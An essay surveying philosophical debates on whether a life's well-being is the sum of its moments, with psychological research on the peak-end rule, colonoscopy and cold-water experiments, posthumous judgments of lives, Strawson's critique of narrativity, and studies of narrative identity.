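contribution to the person's goals × value of those goals × degree to which she deserves success

Two athletes, Fred and Greg, follow the same training program and do equally well. Fred loves practicing alone, while Greg would rather be with his family and has to make himself train. Kauppinen thinks that Greg deserves success more and so has the better story. Suppose a season of training contributes 0.4 towards a title worth 100, and we set desert at 0.5 for Fred and 0.8 for Greg. Multiplying these numbers makes the season worth 20 to Fred and 32 to Greg. If they had lost the championship, the training would have counted against their well-being. This formula doesn't conflict with Velleman's argument, because it uses facts about goals and desert, not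 amounts of momentary well-being.

Hersch and Weltman object that Greg might be so dutiful that training takes him little willpower, while Fred might be so lazy that he struggles even to do what he enjoys. If so, it is unclear why Greg should deserve more. Douglas Portmore, whom Dorsey cites for a view close to Velleman's, emphasizes sacrifice instead. He holds that success benefits people more when they gave something up for it. On that account it doesn't matter how easily Greg got himself to the track, because he still gave up time with his family.

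Connie Rosati thinks narrative relations have no value of their own. In a passage that Hersch and Weltman quote, she says that telling stories about our lives can affect our well-being only "presently and prospectively", by changing our present condition and helping us do better in the future. A divorced woman who comes to see her first marriage as the time when she learned what she wanted may be less bitter and choose better next time. But in Velleman's example the two lives are already equally good day by day, so if stories affect well-being only in this way, they seem to give us no reason to prefer the saved marriage. Rosati's view assumes the least of these views, since nobody doubts that such stories have effects, but it doesn't explain why the man with the encyclopedia seems to be missing something.

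### Letting other times affect the moment

Dorsey agrees that connections between events matter, but he denies that this refutes the additive view, because he thinks well-being at a moment can depend on other times. Suppose a man wanders into a theater packed with college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, a famous college football award. That may be good for him, but Dorsey thinks the same moment is better for a player who worked for years to earn it. If so, the player's past already raises his well-being at that moment, and we can still add up the moments.

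In the saved marriage, for example, Dorsey could add half a point to each of the thirty happy years, and Velleman could give the same 15 points to the life as a whole. The two approaches can therefore rank all lives in the same order, and Dorsey concludes that our reactions to such cases can't tell us whether lifetime well-being is a sum.

Brown, in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life*, replies that Dorsey has to claim more than he argues for. To hold that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, Dorsey has to say that connections contribute to a life only through its moments. And since later success can redeem earlier hardship, he has to let a moment's value depend on the future as well as the past. Brown imagines that the trophy winner behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party a year later that he loses all his friends. The night he won might then turn out to have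 been much less good for him than it seemed. Brown finds this implausible because it would mean that nobody could know how well off a person is until that person's life was over, or perhaps even later.

Not knowing is perhaps the lesser problem, since a woman whose husband is secretly unfaithful may be worse off than she or anyone else realizes. The trophy case is odd because the winner's well-being that night depends on something that hasn't happened yet. Velleman has good examples of why this is odd. When someone dies in mid-career, we don't say he had been doing worse and worse towards the end because he kept acquiring ambitions that death would frustrate. Nor do we say that a deprived childhood wasn't so bad after all because the child's hopes later came true.

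Brown also objects that Dorsey's view undermines the example that led people to think the order of good and bad times matters. The uphill and downhill lives were supposed to have equal totals. If those totals leave out the value of connections, on Dorsey's view we have to add it, and then the totals are unequal and there is nothing left to explain. If the totals already include it, the lives are equally good and our preference for the uphill life is mistaken. Dorsey could reply that the lives were equal only before we counted connections. Brown allows this, but says that anyone who describes the example that way has already accepted Dorsey's view and can't use the example to support it.

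This objection seems weaker. People who prefer the saved marriage needn't have a view on whether its value belongs to particular years. Their preference is some evidence that the connection matters, but it leaves open how the connection affects the total. Brown concedes that the two views are consistent. His worry about the future is more serious, and it explains much of the appeal of counting connections only in the life as a whole.

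### When a fulfilled desire benefits someone

Desire theorists have their own reason to think that later events can affect how well off someone is now. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* is about cases in which a person gets what she wanted only when she no longer wants it. Suppose a novelist spends her last year hoping that her final book will be a success, and it becomes one after her death. If the success benefits her when she has the desire, her last year was better for her than anyone could have known at the time. If it benefits her when the desire comes true, it benefits her when she is dead. If she benefits only while she both wants the thing and has it, the book's success doesn't benefit her at all.

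Velleman would say that it benefits her at no particular time. He thinks a life in which someone forms, pursues and fulfills ambitions may be better as a whole, and that a life story may continue after death.

According to Brown, Dorsey thinks a person plausibly benefits from a fulfilled desire either when they have the desire or when what they desire happens, and that both answers let later events affect earlier well-being. If the benefit comes when the desired thing happens, a man who learns to value something that happened in his youth can make his youth better. Brown replies that we can explain why it was worth working on a project that later succeeded by saying that the whole period went well, without claiming that the success made any day in it better.

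King (2019), in *The good of today depends not on the good of tomorrow*, also asks whether a person's present well-being can depend on itself. Suppose that today's work is better for the person because it leads to a good success, and that the success is better because it completes good work. The value of each then depends partly on the value of the other, and therefore on its own value. One way to avoid this circularity is to say that the value of the work depends on whether the success happens, not on how good it is.

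During the ten bad years, the woman wanted her marriage to become happy. If a fulfilled desire benefits her when she has the desire, those years were less bad in the life where the marriage recovered, and the two lives were never equal moment by moment. So Velleman needs well-being at a moment not to depend on what happens later. His main support is that the alternative conflicts with how we ordinarily talk about a person's past. That is reasonable evidence, but a committed desire theorist may be willing to give up some of these ways of talking.

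### An additive view that leaves the future out

Hersch and Weltman try to keep the sum without letting later events affect earlier moments. In their "atomism", well-being at a moment has three parts. The first is whatever is good for the person just then, such as pleasure. The second comes from how the present looks in light of the past, and the third from what she expects, or could reasonably expect, of the future. A scientist may feel only numb when she wins the Nobel Prize, but she is better off then and at each later moment because she can look back on the work that earned it, whether or not she does.

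This gives much the same result as Dorsey's view for the saved marriage. Each happy year is better because the woman can see it in light of the struggle that led to it. The ten bad years are also better if she had reason to expect the marriage to recover, but her later success doesn't change how good they were.

They accept that this doesn't capture everything people believe about such cases. In Dorsey's example, a physicist named Albert dies a year before finishing his life's work, and a student then completes it for his sake. Hersch and Weltman say that Albert was already better off while alive, because he had trained good students and could expect one of them to finish, and that Albert's life would have been no worse if some freak event had stopped the student. They compare effort to an investment, which we value by its expected return. The comparison seems right for judging whether Albert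 worked wisely, but it is less useful for judging whether his life went well, since two people can invest equally wisely and one of them can still end up poor.

It's also unclear why the past and the future should differ in this way. Hersch and Weltman say that having worked hard is a fact about the scientist now, so her well-being still depends only on the present. But if she is going to win next year, one could equally call that a fact about her now. They need a further reason why her well-being depends on what has happened in the past but, for the future, only on what she could expect to happen.

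Another problem is that the sum depends on how long the winner lives. If the prize makes every later moment better by the same amount, a winner who lives forty more years gets about two thousand times as much from it as one who dies a week later. Hersch and Weltman could put most of the value at the moment of winning or let it fade, but they would have to choose the rate. Velleman avoids the problem because he thinks the prize can complete a life's work however long the winner survives.

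### Whether moments matter at all

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble argues that there is no such thing as well-being at a moment or during a period. Real well-being, he says, gives us reasons to act and in itself makes outcomes better or worse, and only the well-being of whole lives does this. When parents stand over a newborn's crib and want things to go well for her, they want her to have a good life. They want her childhood to be happy for the sake of that life, and don't have a separate wish for it to be happy for its own sake.

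Bramble also argues against Velleman's view of redeemed misfortunes. He thinks that if later events entirely cancel what a misfortune takes away from a life, we shouldn't dread it beforehand or regret it afterwards. But then it is hard to see what we mean by calling it bad for the person at the time.

This is hard to believe about ten bad years of marriage. If a bride learned that she would be miserable for a decade and would later see those years as the foundation of her happiness, she would still have good reason to dread them. Bramble can explain this by saying that the misery would make her life worse in one respect, whatever good came of it. In *Replies to Bradley, Rosati, and Visak* (2021), Bramble gives a similar answer to Rosati, who had asked about people's years in an iron lung or in slavery. But if that is right, later happiness never entirely cancels a misery, and Bramble cannot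 use the bride's dread to argue against well-being at a time.

Bramble further objects that a life of eighty years contains 2,522,880,000 seconds, and that a person would have far too much well-being if her well-being in each of them counted in addition to her lifetime well-being. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, answers that this counts the same goods twice. If Connie's happiness and Tatjana's are each worth 10, the two together are worth 20, and it would be a mistake to add that 20 to the 10 for each and get 40. Bradley himself holds that the basic goods are things like pleasures, friendships or pieces of knowledge, depending on which theory of well-being is right. These goods determine both how good a moment is and how good a life is, so neither the value of moments nor the value of lives is more basic than the other.

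This also helps with Bramble's (2021) argument that hedonists can't explain well-being at a moment, because an instant is too short to contain a pleasure and any choice of a longer moment causes other problems. If the basic goods are pleasures, they can differ in length, so hedonists don't have to choose how long a moment is.

Bradley asks why pleasures should make a life better if they are worthless in themselves. Bramble replies that pleasures do so because of how they feel, and that Bradley would have to give the same explanation of why they are good. Neither seems to gain much from this exchange. Bradley also points out that Bramble is willing to say that stubbing a toe was bad for someone at certain times, meaning that the pains that made his life worse came at those times. We could use that as a definition of momentary well-being, and then little would be left to dispute except whether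 momentary well-being explains lifetime well-being or the reverse.

Bramble imagines a dying person who could be much more comfortable if he took a drug that he has spent most of his life opposing. Bramble says that whether refusing the drug would make his life as a whole better alone determines whether refusing is best for him. Velleman thinks the person's comfort also matters in its own right, but has no common measure for comparing it with the value of his life as a whole. Bramble's view gives a clearer answer, but people who have watched someone die in pain may not agree with it.

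King (2018), in *Pulling Apart Well-Being at a Time and the Goodness of a Life*, keeps both kinds of value and separates them further than Velleman does. King argues against the nearly universal assumption that if two possible lives are alike except that the person is better off for some period in one of them, then that life is better. Someone can reject the plain sum and still assume this, for instance by judging lives by their average or by giving later years more weight.

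Hersch and Weltman describe one of King's examples, an artist called Frances whose work deals with poverty. In one possible life she draws on years when she was poor and dissatisfied. In another her parents support her and she learns about poverty through research. She has more well-being in the comfortable life, but King thinks the life with poverty is better. Hersch and Weltman reply that Frances is better off in her later years if she really was poor, because her achievements then mean more. This supports the view that a life's goodness is the sum of its well-being over time only if the later gain is large enough to make up for the years of poverty, and King would presumably say that we can imagine a smaller gain. We should also be careful not to confuse a better life for Frances with more authentic art.

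## How people judge painful procedures and whole lives afterwards

Arguments about the shape of a life rely heavily on how people react when they compare whole lives. Psychologists have studied similar judgments about episodes of pain that last a minute or half an hour. They can ask people how each moment feels and later how bad the whole episode was, and the overall rating often doesn't match the sum of the ratings for each moment.

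Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, a student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, which is moderately painful. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15 °C without telling him. Some students did the long trial first and others the short one. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 22 chose the long one.

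The students also turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds the average was about 8.4 in the short trial and 8.3 in the long one. During the long trial's extra 30 seconds it fell by 2.65 points, to a level that was still clearly unpleasant. So the long trial had all the pain of the short one, plus more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split almost evenly between the two.

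Confusion about which trial was longer doesn't explain these choices. Six students thought the long trial had been the shorter one and nine noticed no difference, but the students' choices correlated only weakly with their beliefs about length (0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Their choices correlated much more strongly with which trial they remembered as less uncomfortable (0.80). In a second version without the dial, which might have drawn attention to particular moments, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

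Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned any advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. The researchers also doubt that a student who had just finished 60 seconds at 14 °C would turn down a dry towel to keep his hand in slowly warming water. They didn't test this, but they are probably right.

### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people judge an episode afterwards by roughly the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. A related finding, duration neglect, is that an episode's length has little effect on that judgment.

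In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings from 0 to 10, supposedly given every five minutes by someone having an unpleasant experience, such as listening to loud drilling. The readers thought 2-5-8-4 was much less bad than 2-5-8, although it adds five minutes of discomfort and raises the total from 15 to 19. The peak is 8 in both, but the last rating drops from 8 to 4, so the average of peak and end drops from 8 to 6.

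The plain average goes down too, from 5 to 4.75, so this pair can't show whether people care especially about peaks and ends or just average everything. A series ending in 6 would separate the two explanations:

| Ratings | Total | Average of all ratings | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2-5-8-4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2-5-8-6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Someone who averages all the pain ratings should find an episode rated 2-5-8-6 worse than one rated 2-5-8, while someone who follows the peak-end rule should find it better. Both methods ignore how long an episode lasts.

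*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) describes an experiment that varied duration directly. People watched pleasant film clips, such as views of a coral reef, and unpleasant ones, such as an amputation. Each clip came in two lengths, about 45 seconds and about two minutes. The average of the peak and end ratings correlated 0.77 with people's later ratings of the pleasant clips and 0.69 with those of the unpleasant ones. Once the researchers controlled for this average, duration's correlation with the later ratings was 0.06 for the pleasant clips and −0.02 for the unpleasant ones.

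### A longer colonoscopy

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tried adding a milder ending to colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube. The 682 patients rated their pain at its worst at about 8 out of 10 on average, although most had received painkillers or sedatives. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. Nobody told the patients which group they were in.

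Pain over the last three minutes averaged 1.7 in the group with the extra time and 2.5 in the other group. Afterwards, patients in the first group rated their total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 in the second. The peak-end rule fits these figures well. The average of the worst pain and the final pain was 4.85 in the first group and 5.3 in the second, a difference of 0.45, which is close to the 0.5 difference in the ratings.

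The researchers hoped that a better memory would make patients more willing to come back. Over about five years, 53% of those who had the longer procedure had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of those who had the usual one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and any abnormal findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher for the longer-procedure group, with a margin of error from 2% to 96%. Most of the difference came from patients who had seemed unlikely to return, of whom 43% came back after the longer procedure and 32% after the usual one. The effect on memory is much better established than the effect on behavior, especially since not every patient needed a second colonoscopy.

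Before the trial, Kahneman and colleagues had noticed an ethical problem with such a procedure. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a future memory, but patients who had tried both versions would probably choose the longer one again. We usually trust a choice more when it comes from experience, though here the experience seems to have misled the patients. The researchers doubted there was a simple answer to which preference a doctor should follow.

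### How large the effect is

Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results on the peak-end rule. On average, the peak and end of an experience had a correlation of 0.581 with people's later judgments of it (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). How long the experience lasted had essentially no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted people's judgments about as well as the peak and end did.

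People whose best and latest moments are very happy tend to be happy in between, so peaks and ends would predict later judgments even if people gave them no special weight. The large correlation therefore does not by itself show that people give them extra weight. To test that, researchers have to control for average happiness over the whole period.

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2024), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tested how well people's happiest and last moments in everyday life predict their later ratings of how happy they were. For four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland recorded their happiness several times a day, giving 131,575 reports. Afterwards they rated how happy they had been in general. On their own, the happiest moment and the last moment had correlations of 0.48 and 0.51 with this rating. In an equation that combined the happiest moment,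 the last moment and the average of all moments, the weights were 0.133, 0.136 and 0.515. Adding the happiest and last moments to the average had a real but small effect, raising the share of the variation in ratings that the equation explained from 45.7% to 48.1%.

The result also depended on the question. For participants who were asked to estimate their average answer over the four weeks, neither the happiest moment nor the last one made a detectable difference, though their happiest day or week did. Scharbert and colleagues suggest that relying on peaks and ends may be a reasonable way to form a general view of oneself. For example, someone's recent experiences show where her life is heading, which an average would hide. Mah and Bernstein (2019) concluded that the peak-end rule probably has little or no effect on how people judge small, simple pleasures.

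### Adding up moments of experience

If more pain can leave a better memory, we need some other way to say how bad an episode was. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest adding up how each moment felt. They call the pleasure or pain of a moment its instant utility, and a person's later verdict on the whole episode its remembered utility. The total utility of an episode is

total utility = Σ u(t) × Δt

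where u(t) is the rating at time t, positive for pleasure and negative for pain, and Δt is the time between ratings. With ratings five minutes apart, 2-5-8 comes to −75 and 2-5-8-4 to −95.

To show how economists can go wrong by relying on people's choices, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin imagine a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He never remembers the shock, so every morning he is indifferent between them. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, even though one hurts him.

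For the sum to be meaningful, the scale must have a real zero, at which an experience is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin argue that people can recognize such a point, much as they can tell when water feels neither hot nor cold. The numbers must also be comparable with lengths of time, so that a minute at 8 is as bad as two minutes at 4. Adding up or comparing different people's pain also requires their ratings to mean the same thing. There is some evidence that they roughly do. In an earlier colonoscopy study, an observer's estimates of patients' pain during the procedure had a correlation of 0.71 with the patients' own later judgments.

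The other conditions are temporal neutrality and separability of times, which holists about lifetime well-being dispute. Separability allows some effects of order. The tenth bite of a cake is less enjoyable than the first, for instance, and its lower rating already reflects that. But separability rules out giving a moment extra value because of its place in a story. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both assumptions and considers what would follow from building the theory on remembered utility instead.

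We can conclude that the long trial in the cold-water experiment was worse than the short one without most of these conditions. The long trial included everything in the short one plus another half-minute, so it was worse on any scale where that half-minute was worse than taking the hand out of the water.

The colonoscopy case is less clear, because a bad memory can itself be painful. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin count the slide shows and stories after a safari as part of what makes the safari worth having. By the same reasoning, a patient who dreads her next colonoscopy less feels better in the meantime, and this might outweigh the extra minute of discomfort that improved her memory of the last one.

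They apply the sum only where "a separate value judgment" has made pleasure and pain the relevant standard, and they don't claim that it measures everything that matters in a life. That standard is easy to accept for a medical procedure, but many people would not accept it for a marriage or a career.

### Judging the lives of other people

Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001), in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, asked people to judge whole lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as better than the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. The researchers call this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died in a car crash at 24. Participants also rated a terrible life as more desirable if some years that were only moderately bad were added to the end. They call this the Alexander Solzhenitsyn effect, after the Russian writer who survived Soviet labor camps.

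Suppose the wonderful life has thirty years at 9, and we add five years at 5. The total rises from 270 to 295, while the average falls from 9 to about 8.4 and the average of peak and end falls from 9 to 7. Participants could therefore have been averaging here too. But Diener, Wirtz and Oishi also found that extra years made less difference in the middle of a life than at the end. Moving the extra years doesn't change the average, so participants seem to have given the ending extra weight.

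The Solzhenitsyn effect looks like the cold-water mistake on a larger scale. If the added years are bad for the person, it is hard to see how they make his life more desirable. A participant might reply that surviving the worst and reaching calmer times has some value in itself. That could be true of Solzhenitsyn, who lived to see his books published. It is less convincing if the only good thing about the extra years is that they are less awful than the earlier ones.

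Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, tested whether events after a person's death change how others judge that person's life. They asked 68 American students to rate short life stories from 0 to 100. In one story, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease, and the world praises him until he dies at 75. The students gave his life an average of 86.0 for how good it was. In another version, people find out after his death that the drug causes birth defects and has done more harm than good. The average for that version was 57.9, below the 68.1 for an ordinary man who worked, raised two children and went fly-fishing. The rating for José, a political activist who dies in prison after forty years in terrible conditions, rose from 24.6 to 46.1 in a version where his country later came to see him as a hero.

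One could defend these changes, since Alex wanted to cure people and ended up harming them. But the students also changed their ratings of how much happiness was in each life. Alex's fell from 84.8 to 71.7, and José's rose from 30.0 to 38.8. Events after their deaths could not have changed how happy either man felt. Rozin and Stellar think the students may have let a good or bad ending influence how they judged the rest of the life, or struggled to set aside something they knew and the man didn't. These effects could explain some of the change in how good they thought the lives were. Their ratings of Alex may also reflect the harm he did to others rather than his own well-being.

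Religious students reacted in much the same way as the others, although Rozin and Stellar didn't ask whether they believed in an afterlife. A preference for better stories doesn't explain the students' judgments either. Another 38 students rated how interesting a book or film each life would make, and these ratings had almost no relation to how good the first group thought the lives were. José's life, with its posthumous triumph, ranked as the most interesting story but the second-worst life.

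### Whether the findings debunk the shape of a life

The peak-end rule might explain away the preference for lives that improve. Temkin's two lives have equal totals, but the average of peak and end is 90 for the rising life and 50 for the declining one. People who judged lives by this shortcut would strongly prefer the rising life whether or not it was better. The same shortcut leads people to choose extra pain, so perhaps we shouldn't treat their preference for rising lives as evidence about what makes a life good. Fletcher's view that the very end of life counts for more is especially vulnerable to this argument.

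The mistake seems to come from how people evaluate things that last for some time, and it doesn't require a bad memory. The people who preferred 2-5-8-4 had the ratings in front of them. Velleman's readers don't have to remember anything either, because he describes both lives to them, but they could still be making the same mistake.

A better reply is that judgments of painful procedures and judgments of whole lives respond differently to correction. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people always agree that the length of a pain matters once someone draws their attention to it. Velleman expects most readers to prefer the improving life even though they know the totals are equal.

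An error can persist after it is pointed out, as when two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. But the only measure that would show the two lives to be equally good is the sum of their moments, and the holist and the additive theorist disagree about whether to use that sum. Temkin's example also differs from the case of the extra half-minute in the water, because neither of his lives consists of the other with something bad added.

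The debunking argument shows that people would probably prefer improving lives to declining ones even if improving lives were no better. It can't show that they are no better, but it makes the preference rather weak evidence by itself. The evidence is weaker still when the two lives have different endings, as they nearly always do in these examples.

The argument is much weaker against Velleman's example of the troubled marriage. The woman's two possible lives are equally good in their best, worst and last years, so the peak-end rule gives no reason to prefer either. The rule also can't explain why success after hard work seems to make for a better life than an equal rise through unearned luck. *Do Good Lives Make Good Stories?* also makes this comparison.

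Fuhrer and Cova (2022), in *What makes a life meaningful?*, found that ordinary people judge how meaningful a life is partly by the order of its parts and whether they form a coherent whole. But the participants also gave a lot of weight to morality, so their answers may not tell us much about well-being.

Duration neglect also weakens some intuitions against adding up moments, such as the one about the long-lived oyster. People who judge a life by a few of its moments would reject the oyster's life whether it lasted a year or a million years, so their reaction is poor evidence that a million years of faint pleasure couldn't add up to something very good.

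## A person who does not see life as a story

In *Against Narrativity* (2004), the British philosopher Galen Strawson writes that he has "absolutely no sense" of his life as a narrative. He knows plenty about his past and remembers some of it vividly, including the water rushing up as he fell out of a boat. But he doesn't feel that this happened to the self that now remembers it. He isn't very interested in his past or concerned about his future, and he doesn't care what he has made of his life.

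Many philosophers and psychologists think people need to see their lives as stories to live well, or even to be fully persons. If they are right, Strawson lacks something important. Velleman's claim was different, since an early struggle might give meaning to a later success even if the person never connected the two.

### Diachronic and episodic people

A person can think of herself as a whole human being or as an inner self, and Strawson's argument depends on distinguishing the two. The novelist Henry James wrote that one of his early books seemed to be the work of "quite another person". He knew he was the human being who had written it, but he didn't feel he was the same self.

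Strawson calls people diachronic if they naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the further future, and episodic if they don't. The difference is a matter of degree, and even a strongly episodic person may feel that an old embarrassment happened to her. Being episodic has nothing to do with poor memory. John Updike had a powerful memory and a very steady character, and so plenty of psychological connectedness with his past, yet he said he always felt that he was just beginning. Strawson suspects that genes largely determine which kind someone is, though his evidence comes mostly from his friends, his parents and his reading. He counts Montaigne, Virginia Woolf and Bob Dylan as episodic and Plato, Augustine and Dostoevsky as diachronic.

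Someone can be diachronic without seeing her life as a story. She may feel that everything in her past happened to her and still think of it as one thing after another. To see it as a story, she must at least tend to look for a pattern in it, which Strawson calls form-finding. She may also fit the pattern to a familiar kind of plot (story-telling) or alter the facts without realizing it (revision). Strawson says he does none of these things, but admits he could be wrong about revision, since he wouldn't notice himself doing it.

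Strawson rejects both the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they must do so to live well. Someone could accept either claim without the other. Sartre thought that people can't help turning their lives into stories and that the habit makes them inauthentic. On Strawson's reading, Plutarch thought that people should see their lives as stories even if it doesn't come naturally.

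### Quests, directions and self-made persons

Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *After Virtue* (1981) that a person's life has the unity of a quest for the good. In passages that Strawson quotes, he says that to ask what is good for me is to ask how I might best live out that unity and complete it, and that a life succeeds or fails as a quest does. MacIntyre also describes the good life as one spent seeking the good life. Although this sounds circular, he seems to mean that people find out what they are looking for partly by looking.

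Charles Taylor reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks people can't help guiding themselves by some idea of what is good, so they have to judge where they stand in relation to it, and therefore which way their lives are heading. He thinks they can grasp this only by understanding their lives as unfolding stories. Strawson objects to the last two steps. A man who values honesty can notice that he has just misled a friend, and put it right, without asking whether his life is heading towards honesty. Even if he does ask, he can look for a trend without constructing a story, just as a doctor can see that a patient's blood pressure has risen for ten years without knowing what else happened in those years.

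Marya Schechtman held, in a book from the 1990s, that a person creates her identity by forming a story of her life, and that she needs an explicit story, told in the conventional order, to develop fully as a person. On her view, the story has to be basically accurate, and any part of it that the person can't put into words is only partly hers. Strawson points out that on this view he isn't really a person.

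Schechtman replied in 2007 with a weaker version of her view that separates being a person from being a self. To be a person, someone only has to recognize that her past affects what she owes and may do now, and that her present actions will affect her future. She doesn't have to tell a story about her life or feel close to the girl she used to be. To be the same self over time, she also has to identify emotionally with her past and future. On this version, Strawson can be one person all his life even if none of his selves lasts very long.

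### What one man's case can refute

The psychological claim is that every normal person experiences life as a story, so a single exception refutes it. Strawson is one if he describes himself accurately. Matti Hyvärinen, in *'Against Narrativity' Reconsidered*, says he too easily recognizes himself in the description of an episodic person, although he studies narrative. But these cases don't refute the weaker claim that most people see their lives as stories. Strawson himself takes diachronic people to be the norm, and Lukić (2024) argues that the exceptions are very few.

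*Against Narrativity* depends heavily on Strawson's report of his own experience, as *Spectator to One's Own Life* points out. People are often wrong about how their minds work, and perhaps Strawson unknowingly has a life story. Strawson calls this a standoff. He does have a good answer to the argument that even making coffee involves a narrative because we have to do things in the right order. If that counts as a narrative, the claim that everyone is a storyteller becomes trivial. Anyone who thinks Strawson has an unconscious life story needs to say what it leads him to do that memory and planning wouldn't.

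Strawson's case is weaker evidence against the ethical claim, because it counts against that claim only if he is living well, and a person can be content with his life while missing something. *Spectator to One's Own Life* argues that a life without any sense of lasting through time would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. Strawson answers a similar charge by citing Montaigne, who said that he had a dreadful memory and was better at friendship than at anything else. Strawson also compares living well to playing an instrument, since years of practice shape how a musician plays even if she never thinks about them.

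The comparison explains how an episodic man can be kind or brave, but promises are harder to account for. To keep a promise he made last year, he has to see that it still binds him. Strawson accepts that his past has a special moral relevance to him now. This answers the charge that he lacks integrity, but it also means that he meets Schechtman's weaker condition for being a person. Her weaker view therefore survives, although it's no longer clear why we should call it narrative, since a company also treats its old contracts as binding without having a life story.

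In *What's Missing in Episodic Self-Experience*, Stokes objects that Strawson says nothing important depends on being diachronic, but describes only episodic experience in any detail. Stokes thinks Strawson can't show that episodic people miss nothing until he explains what diachronic people have, and turns to Kierkegaard for an account of it. The objection seems fair, but it applies equally to diachronic philosophers who find the episodic life empty without having lived it.

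On another version of MacIntyre's view, a life might go better if its parts in fact fit together, whatever the person thinks about it. Strawson replies that every life has unity in this sense, and that even dogs and horses can be the subjects of excellent biographies. This reply is inadequate because MacIntyre cares whether the quest succeeds, and a biographer can write an excellent book about someone who failed.

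Velleman can also still say that Strawson's life as a whole matters for him, because Strawson, unlike Velleman's cow, has the capacity to care about the shape of his life, even if he doesn't use it much. Desire theorists who give priority to desires about one's whole life have less basis for saying this. On their view, if Strawson has hardly any such desires, his good depends mostly on what he wants at particular times.

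### What life-story research has found

Psychologists use the term "narrative identity" for the story that a person tells herself about her life and keeps updating. Dan McAdams began much of the research. *Narrative Identity*, which he wrote with Kate McLean, describes this story as combining a reconstructed past with an imagined future. In his two- to three-hour interviews, people divide their lives into chapters and describe high points, low points and turning points. Coders then look for redemption sequences, in which something bad leads to something good. For example, a man might say that losing his job made him a better father.

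*Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed 60 of these interviews with people in their mid-fifties from the Chicago area. People with more redemption sequences scored higher on an index of flourishing. However, half of that index measured commitment to helping future generations, which is admirable but not necessarily good for the person who has it.

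*The Incremental Validity of Narrative Identity in Predicting Well-Being* (2016), a review by Jonathan Adler and colleagues, concluded that features of life stories predict well-being beyond what personality traits and circumstances predict. Accounting for traits matters because cheerful, outgoing people might simply tell more cheerful stories. The evidence was strongest for the motives and emotions in the stories and the meaning narrators draw from events, and weaker for the stories' structure. *The empirical structure of narrative identity*, based on 2,565 stories from 855 people, likewise reports that motives and emotions had the most reliable link with well-being.

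The research gives more support to having a life story about achievement and closeness to other people than to having a coherent one. This is awkward for the philosophers who defend life stories, because they mostly recommend unity.

Even that support may come from how positive people's stories are. In *Narrative identity does not predict well-being when controlling for emotional valence*, Gehrt, Nielsen and colleagues (2023) asked 235 people to write their life stories. Researchers had often found that well-being goes with agency (being in control and getting things done) and communion (closeness to others). Once Gehrt and colleagues accounted for how positive each story was and how people generally experience their memories, agency predicted only one of the well-being measures and communion predicted none.

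They may have controlled for too much. How positive a story is depends partly on what happened and partly on how the narrator interprets it, and a believer in life stories thinks the interpretation is what affects well-being. Lilgendahl and McAdams studied 88 adults in midlife and controlled for how good or bad the events were. People who interpreted their pasts more positively still had higher well-being.

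Studies that follow people for years add a little evidence. Lind, Ture and colleagues (2024), in *Narrative Identity, Traits, and Trajectories of Depression and Well-Being*, had 157 adults write about their greatest challenge each year for nine years, producing 1,211 accounts. Themes of agency and communion were associated with higher well-being and less depression, even after accounting for personality traits. Ture, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Agency and Communion Across Nine Years of Middle Adulthood*, interviewed 128 adults at about 55, 60 and 65. People whose stories contained more of both themes had higher well-being at 65. But the stories hardly changed over the decade, and the small changes didn't predict well-being.

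So if a woman of 55 tells a story full of agency, we can expect her to be doing fairly well at 65, but we can't conclude that she would do better if she changed her story. Ture and colleagues couldn't rule that out either, because they had so little change to study.

### Retelling a life as a hero's journey

Experiments can test whether changing the story helps. Rogers and colleagues borrowed a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell found in heroic tales from many cultures. In this plot, a hero leaves ordinary life on a quest, meets allies and obstacles, is transformed, and returns to help others.

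They first turned the plot into a questionnaire. Among 592 Americans, how closely a person's life resembled a hero's journey correlated at 0.74 with how meaningful they found it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the questionnaire's statements is "My life has a clear objective", and agreeing with that is already close to finding life meaningful. Only three of the 21 statements mention a story, a narrative arc or a hero. Someone like Strawson could flatly reject those three, score the maximum on the other 18, and still average 6.1 out of 7, while a typical participant averaged about 5.

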